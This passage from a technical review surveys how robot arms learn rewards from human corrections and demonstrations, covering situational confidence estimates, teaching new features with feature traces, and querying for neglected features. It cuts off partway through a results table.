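Another twelve people each corrected the arm while it followed a fixed path without learning. In each run, they pushed it once to try to change its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. This let them treat the same push as explicable or inexplicable, depending on which features they assumed the robot knew.

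β was significantly higher for pushes aimed at a known feature than for pushes aimed at an unknown one (p = 0.0017), where it was mostly near zero. It also varied much more for known features, since some people pushed more efficiently than others. Pushes aimed at unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something wrong from them.

In the user study, twelve participants corrected a robot arm that learned as they pushed it. None had used this arm before, though ten had a technical background. The two-by-two design compared fixed with estimated β, and corrections to known features with corrections to unknown ones. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Before each task, the participants watched the faulty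 path and the path they should teach.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference in feature values between the desired path and the path the arm took. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is large when a robot repeatedly learns something and then has to unlearn it.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
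| Distance the weights moved | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), for example having to undo their corrections less often. They did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push about the angle of the cup avoids learning the wrong thing from it, but still does not learn to hold the cup upright.

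These results are encouraging but narrow. Twelve people are too few to show that estimating β has no downside when the features are right. The robot also relied on the distributions from the earlier study, which used the same arm and the same kinds of corrections. A robot in a new home would need its own calibration data, and Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to get it. The 2020 paper's correction results are the ones from 2018, so they are not a replication.

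In a follow-up, *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to shared control, where a person steers an arm and the robot helps once it has guessed the goal. They estimated a separate β for each goal the robot knew. The person keeps full control if β for the most likely goal is 1 or less. Otherwise, her share of control is 1/β, so a β of 4 leaves her with a quarter.

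In one test on a simulated arm, Zurek and colleagues followed an ideal path towards a goal the robot did not know. The robot's probability for one of its known goals quickly rose to 1, because the robot compared the known goals only with each other. A robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong place. But β stayed low for every known goal, so their robot would have left the person in control. In their user study, their method also did better than earlier ones when the robot did not know the goal.

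### When a known feature explains the wrong thing

A high β shows only that some set of weights fits the input. If a known feature changes together with the missing one, the robot can fit the input very well and still draw the wrong conclusion. This happened in the third demonstration scenario, where keeping the cup away from the body sometimes also kept it away from the laptop.

In the coffee example, a robot that has seen only the old room can explain every choice by a penalty for being close to the laptop. The best-fitting β is then the highest value available, as it would be if she cared about the laptop.

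Corrections have the same weakness. If pushing the arm away from her body is also the easiest way to move it away from the laptop, then E equals E* and the estimate of β has no upper limit. The robot then makes close to a full update and wrongly learns that she wants the arm farther from the laptop.

More varied input can expose the mistake. Adding the choices from the new room lowers β to about 0.8, and in the third scenario the robot's confidence was low once it had all twelve demonstrations. But the person has little reason to provide varied input, since the robot behaves well in the old room. Bobu and colleagues say robots need better ways to ask for diverse input and to show people what they have learned.

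*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that the person correct the robot by moving an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so any change in the features must come from moving that object. For example, moving the laptop changes the cup's distance from the laptop but not from the person. This removes the ambiguity for features that depend on movable objects, but not for features like the arm's speed.

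### Low confidence without a missing feature

The opposite error is a low β when the robot has the right feature. This happened with single demonstrations in the fourth scenario, because people lowered the cup more gradually than the robot's formula favoured. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with features that people find unintuitive, such as total energy or a feature a neural network has learned. More demonstrations solved the problem for the table, but an owner at home may give only one or two.

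Confusing input can also come from a feature that the robot learned badly or that the person neglected to demonstrate, and separating these causes requires other methods. More fundamentally, Bobu and colleagues note that β does not show whether the robot lacks a feature or has a wrong model of the person. The estimate for corrections assumes that people look for the easiest push. If they do not, β will be low even when the robot has every feature it needs.

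Some evidence suggests that people's corrections depend on more than the task. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put shapes into holes of the matching colour. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak. When the robot usually failed, the correlation was significantly weaker if its movements exaggerated where it was going than if it took the shortest path.

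People also misjudged when to step in. When the robot usually succeeded, they corrected about 10 per cent of the attempts that would have worked anyway, compared with 2 per cent when it usually failed. They missed about 11 per cent of the necessary corrections when the robot usually failed, compared with 3 per cent when it usually succeeded. An unnecessary correction could make a robot look for a missing feature when none is missing. The study did not measure β, so we don't know how often this would happen.

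A wrong model of the person can also produce false confidence. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger. Across these simulations, assuming noisy rationality harmed reward learning far more than switching from one kind of human error to another did when the robot knew the kind. The robot used a fixed β, but estimating it might not have revealed the problem, since the wrong reward explains the short-sighted path well.

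The timing of a correction might help to separate these causes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the moment a person steps in helps a robot infer the goal early in a correction, but adds little to a precise estimate of the goal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 people. It assumes only that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, which is weaker than assuming that people push the robot near-optimally. Both papers cite situational confidence as an existing way to handle corrections that a robot's model cannot explain. They use timing to infer goals and predict corrections, so whether it can also reveal a missing feature is still an open question.

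### Why more features make detection harder

Giving the robot a longer list of features can reduce the chance that one is missing. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than robots that simply obeyed, whereas robots with missing features sometimes did worse. But a longer list also makes it harder to detect any feature that is still missing, because the robot can explain more corrections by adjusting the weights on the features it has.

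The formula for corrections shows why. Suppose a person pushes with an effort of 10 for a reason unrelated to the known features, so the direction of the push is random with respect to them. Suppose also that the features are independent and change in proportion to the push. With seven joints, λ = 1 and one known feature, the least effort that changes the feature by the same amount averages about 1.4. The gap between the two efforts therefore averages about 8.6, and a gap of that size gives a β of about 0.4.

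If the easiest push has to reproduce the changes in three features at once, the least effort averages about 4.3 and β is about 0.6. With six features, the least effort averages about 8.6 and β is about 2.5. With seven, only the original push reproduces all the changes, so E equals E* and the features appear to explain every push perfectly.

Bobu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating β for each feature separately. But each added feature is another one that an unrelated push might happen to change efficiently. The same difficulty arises with demonstrations, since a reward with enough adjustable parts can make almost any single path look optimal.

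Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and see only one solution, a larger and more varied set of inputs. Each input alone may fit some choice of weights, but with enough varied inputs, no single choice will fit them all. Their demonstration study used only three features, so it does not show how much more input a robot with many features would need.

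## Teaching a new feature by demonstrating it alone

A robot needs a new feature to act on a correction that its existing features cannot explain. One option is deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), in which people demonstrate the whole task and a neural network learns to compute the reward directly from raw measurements, such as the robot's joint positions. The network must learn from the same few demonstrations both which aspects of the situation matter and how much each one matters.

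*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, FERL, in which the person teaches only the missing feature, using short movements called feature traces, and the robot learns the feature's weight afterwards. A trace starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm over the middle of the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights. She doesn't have to score any position, a task people do unreliably.

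### From an unexplained push to a new feature

The robot asks for traces when its situational confidence β is low:

1. The robot follows its planned path, and the person pushes the arm. The robot estimates β from the push.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is below it, the robot pauses and asks for traces, typically ten.
3. The robot trains a small neural network on the traces. The network takes in a raw state (the positions of the joints and objects at one moment) and returns one number, the value of the new feature.
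4. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It goes back to the push it could not explain and updates its weights using the longer list.
6. It returns the arm to where it was before the teaching and plans a new path.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the same work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at 0.1 without much tuning.

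The robot needs the original push because the traces show where the feature is strong, but not how much the person cares about it compared with everything else. To avoid unintended learning, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which is normally the new one right after the teaching.

In the coffee example, the person would teach the robot a feature for closeness to herself. Her push had changed this feature more than closeness to the laptop, so the robot puts a penalty of 0.8 on closeness to the person and leaves the laptop's penalty at zero. In the new room, the two paths now have penalties of 0.64 and 0.08, so the robot takes the second one, as she wants. This assumes she taught the feature perfectly.

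### Training on pairs of states

Let φ(s) be the network's value for a state s. The training treats each trace as a set of comparisons and gives the probability that s has more of the feature than s′ as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

This has the same form as the noisily rational model, but it compares amounts of one feature instead of rewards. In each pair of states from a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value, so the loss for the pair is −log P(earlier ≻ later). The loss is 0.69 if the values are equal, 0.31 if the earlier one is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Because the loss is always finite, a few pairs in the wrong order, for example from an unsteady hand, do not ruin the training.

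Order within each trace is not enough. The network could give one trace values falling from 10 to 9 and another values falling from 2 to 0. Both would be in the right order, but a position well away from the laptop at the end of the first trace would score higher than a position directly above it at the start of the second. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. For any two starts, or any two ends, the network pays

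−½ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ log P(s′ ≻ s)

This loss is smallest when the two values are equal.

A few traces give the network many comparisons. In 2021, Bobu and colleagues reported an average trace length of 39 states. A trace of that length contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten contain 7,410. (The 2022 version gives the average as 31 states, which would mean 4,650 ordered pairs.) Ten traces also provide 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 ties. Because there are so few ties by comparison, the network could learn values that differ widely from one start to another. To prevent this, the researchers entered each tie five times and multiplied its loss by ten.

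These thousands of pairs are far from independent because they all come from ten traces through the space. Repeating one trace ten times would teach the network no more than giving it once. The person therefore has to vary where she starts and which direction she moves, and the quality of the learned feature depends on how well she does this.

Some features have no steady path from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the person can say what percentage of the feature's range a trace starts or ends at. If she says a trace starts at 30 per cent, the training adds 70 per cent of the range to that starting state's value before comparing it with the values of the other starting states.

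### Tests on six features

Bobu and colleagues first taught the features themselves, on a physical arm with seven joints.

| Feature | How the traces run |
|---|---|
| Distance from the table | From high above the table down to its surface |
| Tilt of the cup | From upside down to upright |
| Closeness to a laptop | From above the laptop outwards to a horizontal distance of 0.3 metres |
| Closeness to a laptop that has moved | The same, with the laptop in several places |
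| Closeness to a person | From in front of the person outwards, going farther to the front than to the side |
| Being above or between two objects | Several kinds, some with percentages for the start or end |

The researchers collected 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects, and trained networks on random subsets of these traces. They then compared each network's output with the feature's true formula at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

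With the most data, the errors were far below those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001). More traces reduced the error and made the result depend less on which traces the network got. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature for two objects was the hardest, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

### Comparison with learning everything from demonstrations

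The main comparison was with deep IRL, on three tasks. In each task, the robot already had one feature that mattered and one that did not, the tilt of the cup. It lacked a third feature that mattered as much as the first, which was closeness to the laptop in one task, distance from the table in another and closeness to the person in the third.

FERL learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and its weight from pushes. Deep IRL learned from up to ten demonstrations, and its network could also use the features the robot already had. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose varied demonstrations, some focused on the missing feature and others on the trade-off between features. The demonstrations were also longer than the traces, averaging 61 states, so deep IRL had more data.

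FERL's reward was closer to the true one with any amount of data (p < 0.0001), and it improved steadily as the number of traces grew. Deep IRL's reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations and depended more on which ones it received (p = 0.0254). It captured the rough location of the laptop or the person but not the correct trade-off with the other feature.

To compare behaviour, the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions and scored them by the true reward. FERL's paths were better (p = 0.0001), but its advantage was much smaller than it was for reward error. The test statistics imply that the choice of method accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in reward error that remains after allowing for task and amount of data, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour that remains after allowing for task. This is probably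 because a planner only has to rank the paths between two given points, and many errors in the reward do not change which path ranks first.

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces help. First, a trace isolates one feature, whereas a demonstration mixes together what matters and how the person trades it off. Second, traces pass through places that good demonstrations avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop, so the network gets data about those places. Third, a trace ranks every state along the way, while a demonstration shows only that the path as a whole was good.

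The result applies to small amounts of data. Bobu and colleagues accept that deep IRL might catch up if it had many more demonstrations, but people would have to provide them. FERL also had the advantage that the person giving the traces knew exactly which feature was missing, and the count of states does not reflect this.

### Twelve non-experts in a simulator

The researchers designed the traces in these tests and knew how the algorithm used them. To find out whether other people could teach features, they recruited 12 participants, 11 of them men. All were aged 18 to 30 and had a technical background. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse.

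Participants first watched a video and read a manual with examples of good and bad traces. They practised on one feature for ten minutes and saw a three-dimensional picture of what the robot had learned from them. They then gave ten traces for each of three features (distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person) and received no feedback until they had finished all three.

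The features that participants taught were much better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.0964). With 12 participants, this does not show that the two groups taught equally well, and Bobu and colleagues do not claim it does. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but struggled to produce them with a mouse. Those who did better than average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). This suggests that people can partly judge their own teaching.

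The researchers then repeated the three-task comparison with the participants' features. FERL still learned better rewards than deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. An imperfect feature can therefore be good enough when it is the only one missing.

But the study left out the hardest parts of the loop. The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. In a home, a person would have to notice what bothers her about the robot's motion and work out which feature to teach. The researchers also provided the corrections that set the weights, so no participant went from an unexplained push to a changed reward.

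Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, tested a related approach with 48 people and a robot doing household tasks. When a participant intervened to show that the robot was making a mistake, the robot learned a feature that described the failure and used it to adjust its behaviour. Adding features this way improved the robot's performance and participants' ratings of workload, usability and trust. The study compared this robot with one that added no features, so it supports letting robots add features but does not show that traces are the best way to do it.

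### Teaching every feature before learning any reward

In the first version of FERL, the robot began with a useful list of features and lacked only one. In the 2022 extension, it begins with none. The person teaches each feature with its own set of traces, then demonstrates the task so that the robot can learn the weights. Bobu and colleagues imagine a designer doing this before selling a robot, or an owner who resets one and sets it up for her home.

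The robot learns the weights with a rule much like the one for corrections, but it compares the demonstrations with the best paths under its current reward. A few demonstrations can be enough because there are only one to three weights to learn.

The researchers tested this on rewards that depended on one, two or three equally weighted features. The state counts below are based on the reported averages of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

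| Features in the true reward | Most data for FERL | Most data for deep IRL | States, FERL and deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | 374 and 640 |
| Table, laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 748 and 1,280 |
| Table, laptop, person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 1,122 and 1,920 |

When the researchers taught the features, FERL's rewards were closer to the true ones across the three tasks (p < 0.0001). Deep IRL eventually learned the reward that depended only on the table, and with the full data its paths for that task were as good as FERL's. FERL's paths were better on the other two tasks. The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weak, because a test across all three tasks found no significant difference and the researchers found one only after dropping the easy task.

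When the 12 participants' features replaced the researchers', FERL had no reliable advantage over deep IRL. This differs from the earlier result with the same participants' features, where only one feature was missing and the robot had exact formulas for the others. Here, every feature in the reward could be wrong, and the demonstrations could adjust only the weights. Bobu and colleagues point out that deep IRL again had expert data from the physical arm, and that distances are hard to judge on a flat screen. They expect better results from people who can hold the arm, but could not test this during the pandemic.

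FERL also adds each new feature without checking it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could estimate β again to see whether the longer list of features explains the person's input, or show her what it has learned and let her reject the feature.

### Features that are hard to trace

To give a trace, the person has to know where the feature is strong and where it is weak. For something as abstract as comfort, she may know that she dislikes a motion but not which positions would show why. In a similarity query, she chooses which two of three behaviours are most alike, so she does not have to isolate the feature in this way.

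Sharp constraints are awkward to teach for a different reason. If a cup of coffee must never be above a rug but may go anywhere else, the right feature is 1 above the rug and 0 elsewhere. But a trace from the middle of the rug outwards trains the network to give each position a higher value than the next, even when both are above the rug. The network is therefore likely to learn a gradual slope instead of a sudden drop. The person could give short traces that only cross the edge, but she would need many of them to cover the whole outline.

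Other features depend on information that the network does not have. In these experiments it received positions or orientations at a single moment, so it had no information about speed. A preference can also depend on an object's condition, as when the arm should avoid the laptop only if the cup it carries is open. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* tested this case and found that FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its inputs did not include whether the cup was open. Models that received this information could also learn from "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. Two of these models, which represent the scene as a network of linked objects, correctly learned almost no avoidance when the cup was closed.

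Traces can also be unsafe, because the person has to put the robot where she least wants it, such as above the laptop or in front of someone's face. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, avoided this by having the teacher wear a headset and move a virtual arm. They taught FERL the table, laptop and person features this way and again on a physical arm of the same model, and the errors were similar. For the laptop, the virtual traces gave a lower average error, partly because the headset displayed a translucent column above the laptop showing where to start. With both kinds of traces, the robot learned to keep away from a wider area around the person than the true feature required. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would do.

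Even when a feature is easy to trace, people may not cover enough of the space. Bobu and colleagues propose, but did not test, having the robot choose the starting positions. It could train several networks on the traces so far and ask for a new trace starting where the networks' values differ most.

### Correlated inputs

FERL can learn a new feature without a list of existing ones, but it still needs a list of raw inputs, and the network can rely on the wrong inputs. For example, the feature for a moved laptop needed traces with the laptop in several places, because otherwise the network could have learned closeness to one spot on the table rather than to the laptop.

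The full description of the arm and two objects had 97 numbers: seven joint angles, 27 coordinates for the joints and objects, and 63 numbers for the orientations of the joints. Much of this is redundant, because the joint angles determine the positions and orientations of the whole arm. A network could in principle learn to compute the arm's positions and orientations from the angles, but the researchers got better features by supplying them. The extra numbers also gave the network more accidental patterns to pick up.

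Bobu and colleagues cut the inputs to 36 numbers: the 27 position coordinates and nine for the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on positions and orientations together still made the features for the person and the moved laptop noticeably worse, so the main results come from networks that received only one or the other, whichever suited the feature. For the two-object feature, cutting the inputs further to the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects let the network learn the details it had missed.

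A robot in a home would have to choose for itself whether to learn a feature from positions or orientations. It could train one network on each, using half of the traces, and keep whichever network better predicts the order of states in the other half. In tests, this picked the right kind of input about 85 per cent of the time. When it picked the wrong one, the learned feature was worse than one trained on all the inputs.

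A robot can also ask the teacher questions about a feature. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021), a robot learned nine spatial features, such as whether one object is near another or whether an object is upright. The teacher labelled scenes as showing the feature or not, rather than giving traces. Before the labelling, the robot asked whether the feature concerned a single object, whether relative or absolute positions mattered, and whether size mattered. Dropping the irrelevant inputs made learning considerably faster for all nine features.

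The same experiments extended feature teaching to camera data. The robot first learned each feature from exact positions and sizes in a simulator. It then used this simple version to label 80,000 simulated scenes, and trained a second network on them to recognize the feature from depth-camera points. After 500 labels from the teacher, about ten minutes' work for an expert, the second network was right on at least 80 per cent of test scenes for most of the nine features. Networks trained on camera data with only the teacher's labels did no better than chance on six of the nine. These labels came from a simulated teacher. The method tolerated random errors in up to about 10 per cent of them, but real people's mistakes may follow a pattern that the network would learn.

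Asking which inputs matter does not help if two objects stand side by side in every trace. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* put an irrelevant cup next to a laptop that mattered. Every model, including FERL, learned to avoid the area around both objects when the traces came from moving the arm. When the teacher moved the laptop instead, a model that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature, but FERL still failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers generated these traces themselves and have not yet studied when people would choose to move an object instead of the arm.

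## Telling a missing feature from a badly learned or neglected one

A robot that uses FERL responds to every push it cannot explain by asking for feature traces. But teaching a new feature is the wrong fix if the robot already has the one it needs. The robot may have learned a laptop feature that stopped working when someone moved the laptop. Or the feature may work well, but the person may have neglected it so much while demonstrating the task that the robot could not learn its weight.

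### A feature that fails when an object moves

Lourenço and colleagues addressed the case of a moved laptop in 2023. Their robot learns each feature as a function of the positions of the arm and every object in the room, without identifying which object the feature is about. After someone moves the laptop, the robot plans as if the laptop were still in its old place. If a person then pushes the arm away from the laptop, the push changes none of the features the robot measures. The robot's situational confidence β is therefore low, as it would be if it had never learned about laptops.

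To tell these cases apart, the robot checks whether the push would have made sense if the laptop had stayed where it was:

1. It calculates how far, and in which direction, the object has moved.
2. It takes its planned path and the path after the push, and shifts both back by that amount. They now pass the laptop's old position just as the real paths passed its new one.
3. For each feature, it finds the least effort that would have produced the same change in that feature along the shifted paths.
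4. It compares this with the effort the person actually used, and calculates a new β with the usual formula for corrections.

If the new β is high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object that moved. If the new β is low for every feature, the robot is missing a feature and asks the person to teach it.

Lourenço and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm with seven joints, pushing it with a mouse cursor. The robot had learned one feature for a laptop and another for a vase. When they pushed the arm away from the vase, which had not moved, the ordinary β was high and the robot raised the vase's weight. When they moved the laptop and pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position, neither feature changed along the real paths, and the robot needed the shifted paths.

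| Feature | Total on the real paths, before and after the push | Total on the shifted paths, before and after | Least effort that explains the change | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 and 0 | 20.13 and 18.6 | The same as the actual push | High |
| Vase | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | None | Low |

The laptop total fell by less than 8 per cent, but β depends on whether the person could have produced that fall with less effort, not on its size. If the push had an effort of 10 and λ were 1, β would be 7 / (2 × 10) = 0.35 for the vase and would have no upper limit for the laptop.

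The robot repairs the feature by moving it along with the object. When it needs the feature's value near the laptop's new position, it uses the value at the matching position near the old one. The feature also depends on the arm's joints, so the robot has to calculate joint positions that would put its hand at that matching position. Lourenço and colleagues call this data augmentation, because it extends the feature to situations that its training data did not cover. The person doesn't have to teach anything. The robot then uses the same push to update the feature's weight.

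This experiment shows that the calculation works but gives little evidence of how often it would work in a home. It tested one arrangement of two objects, had no group of participants, and reported no success rate. The push was also the most efficient way to avoid the laptop, whereas real pushes vary a lot in efficiency. The method assumes that each push is about one feature, and an engineer has to choose in advance what counts as a high β. Without information about which object moved, the robot also has to repeat the test for each possible displacement.

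Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the same test could help with new objects. A robot that has never seen a phone could apply a copy of its laptop feature to the phone, then use later corrections to check that guess. This would save the person some teaching, but the robot would sometimes guess wrong.

Like the ordinary β, the new one can be high for the wrong reason. If the laptop is now beside the person and she pushes the coffee away from herself, the robot adjusts its laptop feature and never asks about her. The test also doesn't identify a feature that was wrong from the start because the person gave too few traces. Lourenço and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with the case where β is low because the robot models people's behavior wrongly.

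### What unneeded features cost

A robot that asked for new traces whenever the laptop moved would also learn to avoid it, but the person would have to provide ten more traces after each move, and the robot would add another feature to its list. Lourenço and colleagues worry mainly that a growing list leads to spurious correlations, though they do not test this.

Suppose the laptop moves twice and the person teaches the robot a new feature each time. The robot then has three features, each strong around a place where the laptop has stood. If a bowl stood next to the laptop during the second round of teaching, the second feature may respond to the bowl instead. The robot may then keep avoiding the bowl after the laptop has gone, and a later push near the bowl will have several possible explanations.

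When inputs are closely linked, infinitely many weightings can fit the demonstrations equally well, as *CIVIL* (2025) explains for robots that learn to imitate people from camera images. For instance, if two features always have the same value in the demonstrations, each demonstration gets the same score whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. In a new setting where the features are 1 and 0, those weights give scores of 1, 0 and 3.

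Experiments on irrelevant inputs support the concern. Tien and colleagues saw an almost linear decline in Reacher as they left in more distractor features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trained rewards on 19 numbers describing a robot arm, a table, a laptop and a person. A language model marked which numbers were irrelevant to each instruction, and the training penalized any reward that changed when those numbers did. Without this penalty, the learner needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a method that could only add features got worse over a series of five corrections.

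None of these experiments tested duplicate features that a person taught after an object moved, so they support Lourenço and colleagues' argument only indirectly. But they do suggest that a robot should check its existing features before asking for another.

### Why neglect looks like indifference

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for cases where the feature works but the person neglected it in their demonstrations. The robot looks for features the person may have neglected, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

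People may neglect a feature because they have too much to attend to at once, because some movements are physically awkward, or because the feature rarely comes into play in the room where they are teaching. A standard learner treats this neglect as evidence about what the person wants and infers that the feature hardly matters.

Merker and colleagues change the noisily rational model so that each feature has its own β:

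P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

A high β for a feature means that the person reliably acted on her preference about it, while a β of zero means that the preference had no effect on what she did. But the model depends only on the product of β and θ for each feature. That product is zero if she doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0), and also if she cares a great deal but wasn't paying attention (β = 0). The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so more of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

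Fixing the length of θ separates confidence from weights when there is a single β, but not when each feature has its own. Suppose the features are the tilt of the cup and closeness to the laptop, both scored as costs. Someone who cares only about tilt has cost weights of (1, 0), and if both her β values are 1, the products are (1, 0). Someone else cares more about the laptop than about tilt, with cost weights of (0.6, 0.8). If her β values are 1.67 and 0, the products are again (1, 0). Both sets of weights have length 1, so the robot needs another source of information to tell the two people apart.

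### The variance test

The robot starts by finding the features that the person may have neglected. If she was controlling a feature, its value should be similar in every demonstration. If she wasn't, it should vary widely. Suppose a robot has two features and five demonstrations:

| Feature | Value in each demonstration | Variance | Likelihood of this variance if she attended to the feature | Likelihood if she did not |
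|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop (cm) | 10, 40, 20, 50, 30 | 250 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Tilt of the cup (degrees) | 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The first variance is a hundred times the second, but this ratio isn't meaningful by itself because the units differ. If the laptop feature were measured in millimetres, its variance would be 25,000. The robot therefore compares each variance with the values typical for the same feature when people attend to it and when they don't. The last two columns show invented results of that comparison.

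The robot then multiplies the matching likelihoods for each possible set of neglected features. The product is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 if she neglected only the laptop, 0.015 if she neglected both features, 0.008 if she neglected neither, and 0.001 if she neglected only the tilt. If all four explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected only the laptop is 0.12 / 0.144, or about 83 per cent.

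To find the typical variances, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of attended features. In the robot arm task, β was 80 for the features a demonstrator attended to and 0 for the rest. Each demonstrator gave 20 demonstrations. The researchers repeatedly drew ten of these at random, calculated the variance of each feature, and fitted one curve to the variances of attended features and another to those of neglected ones.

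The multiplication assumes that the features' variances are independent, given which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If the laptop stands next to the person, someone who carefully keeps the cup away from herself will also keep it at a steady distance from the laptop, and the robot will infer that she attended to both. The test can also miss a feature that the room kept almost constant, because its variance would be low even though the demonstrations would contain almost no information about its weight.

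Features that nobody cares about, such as distance to an apple, also vary widely. To avoid asking about them, the robot first filters the list with a language model, GPT-5.2. Each prompt describes the task and one feature. The model must answer 1 only if a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to often lead to a clearly bad outcome, and 0 if this is unclear. Filtering also saves computation, since cutting eight features to four would reduce the possible combinations from 256 to 16.

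The filter uses common sense about typical people, so it can discard an unusual preference. An owner who cares about the apple will never be asked about it. Hwang and colleagues found a related problem when they deleted the inputs that a language model had marked as irrelevant. The learned rewards were poor, probably because some of those inputs mattered. Penalizing the reward for depending on the same inputs worked much better.

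### Asking for new demonstrations and weighting them

The robot then names the features that the person most probably neglected. In the user study, the prompt began with "I am uncertain how to handle" and the name of the feature, then asked the participant to show the movement again with a focus on that feature. Ideally, someone who cares about the laptop will now show how to move around it, while someone who doesn't will continue to ignore it.

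A person who is concentrating on the laptop in the new demonstrations may let the cup tilt. If the robot used the same β for all the demonstrations, the new ones would make tilt look less important than it is, and the old ones would do the same for the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore use two sets of β values. For the old demonstrations, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others, and for the new demonstrations this is reversed. The robot then looks for one set of reward weights that fits both groups.

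In the coffee example, the old distances of 10 to 50 centimetres would now hardly count as evidence about the laptop, but the careful control of tilt would still count fully. The researchers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated demonstrations.

### Tests in simulation

In the main simulations, a robot arm carried coffee over a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The simulated teacher's true reward depended on distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The score for a learned reward, called normalized reward, was the average true reward of the 20 test-set paths it rated highest. This was scaled so that 0 and 1 were the worst and best in the set.

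ASQ did better than asking about random features in all four cases with one neglected feature. It learned faster and ended up with a better reward when the teacher had neglected the laptop, the person or the tilt. Neglecting the table did little harm to begin with, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to stay at a good height. ASQ also did better when the teacher neglected two features, by a margin that depended on the pair. It matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and the language-model filter.

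These simulated teachers chose their paths using the same model the robot used to interpret them, so the results show that ASQ works when its assumptions are right. In one respect the simulation was harder than real life, because the teachers completely ignored every feature the robot hadn't asked about. A real person would probably still take some care to keep the cup upright.

### Twelve people and a physical arm

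Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a physical robot arm to carry a mug. The robot asked each participant for demonstrations in three ways: by naming the neglected feature, by giving no guidance, and by first moving the mug in the way it currently rated best. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about distance to people, and three for one that had learned too little about distance to the laptop.

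The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the normalized reward changed. In the main analysis, they used the two sets of β values only when the robot had named the feature, because otherwise it had no grounds to assume what the participant was attending to.

| What the robot did before asking | Separate β values for old and new demonstrations? | Mean change in normalized reward |
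|---|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | Yes | +0.021 |
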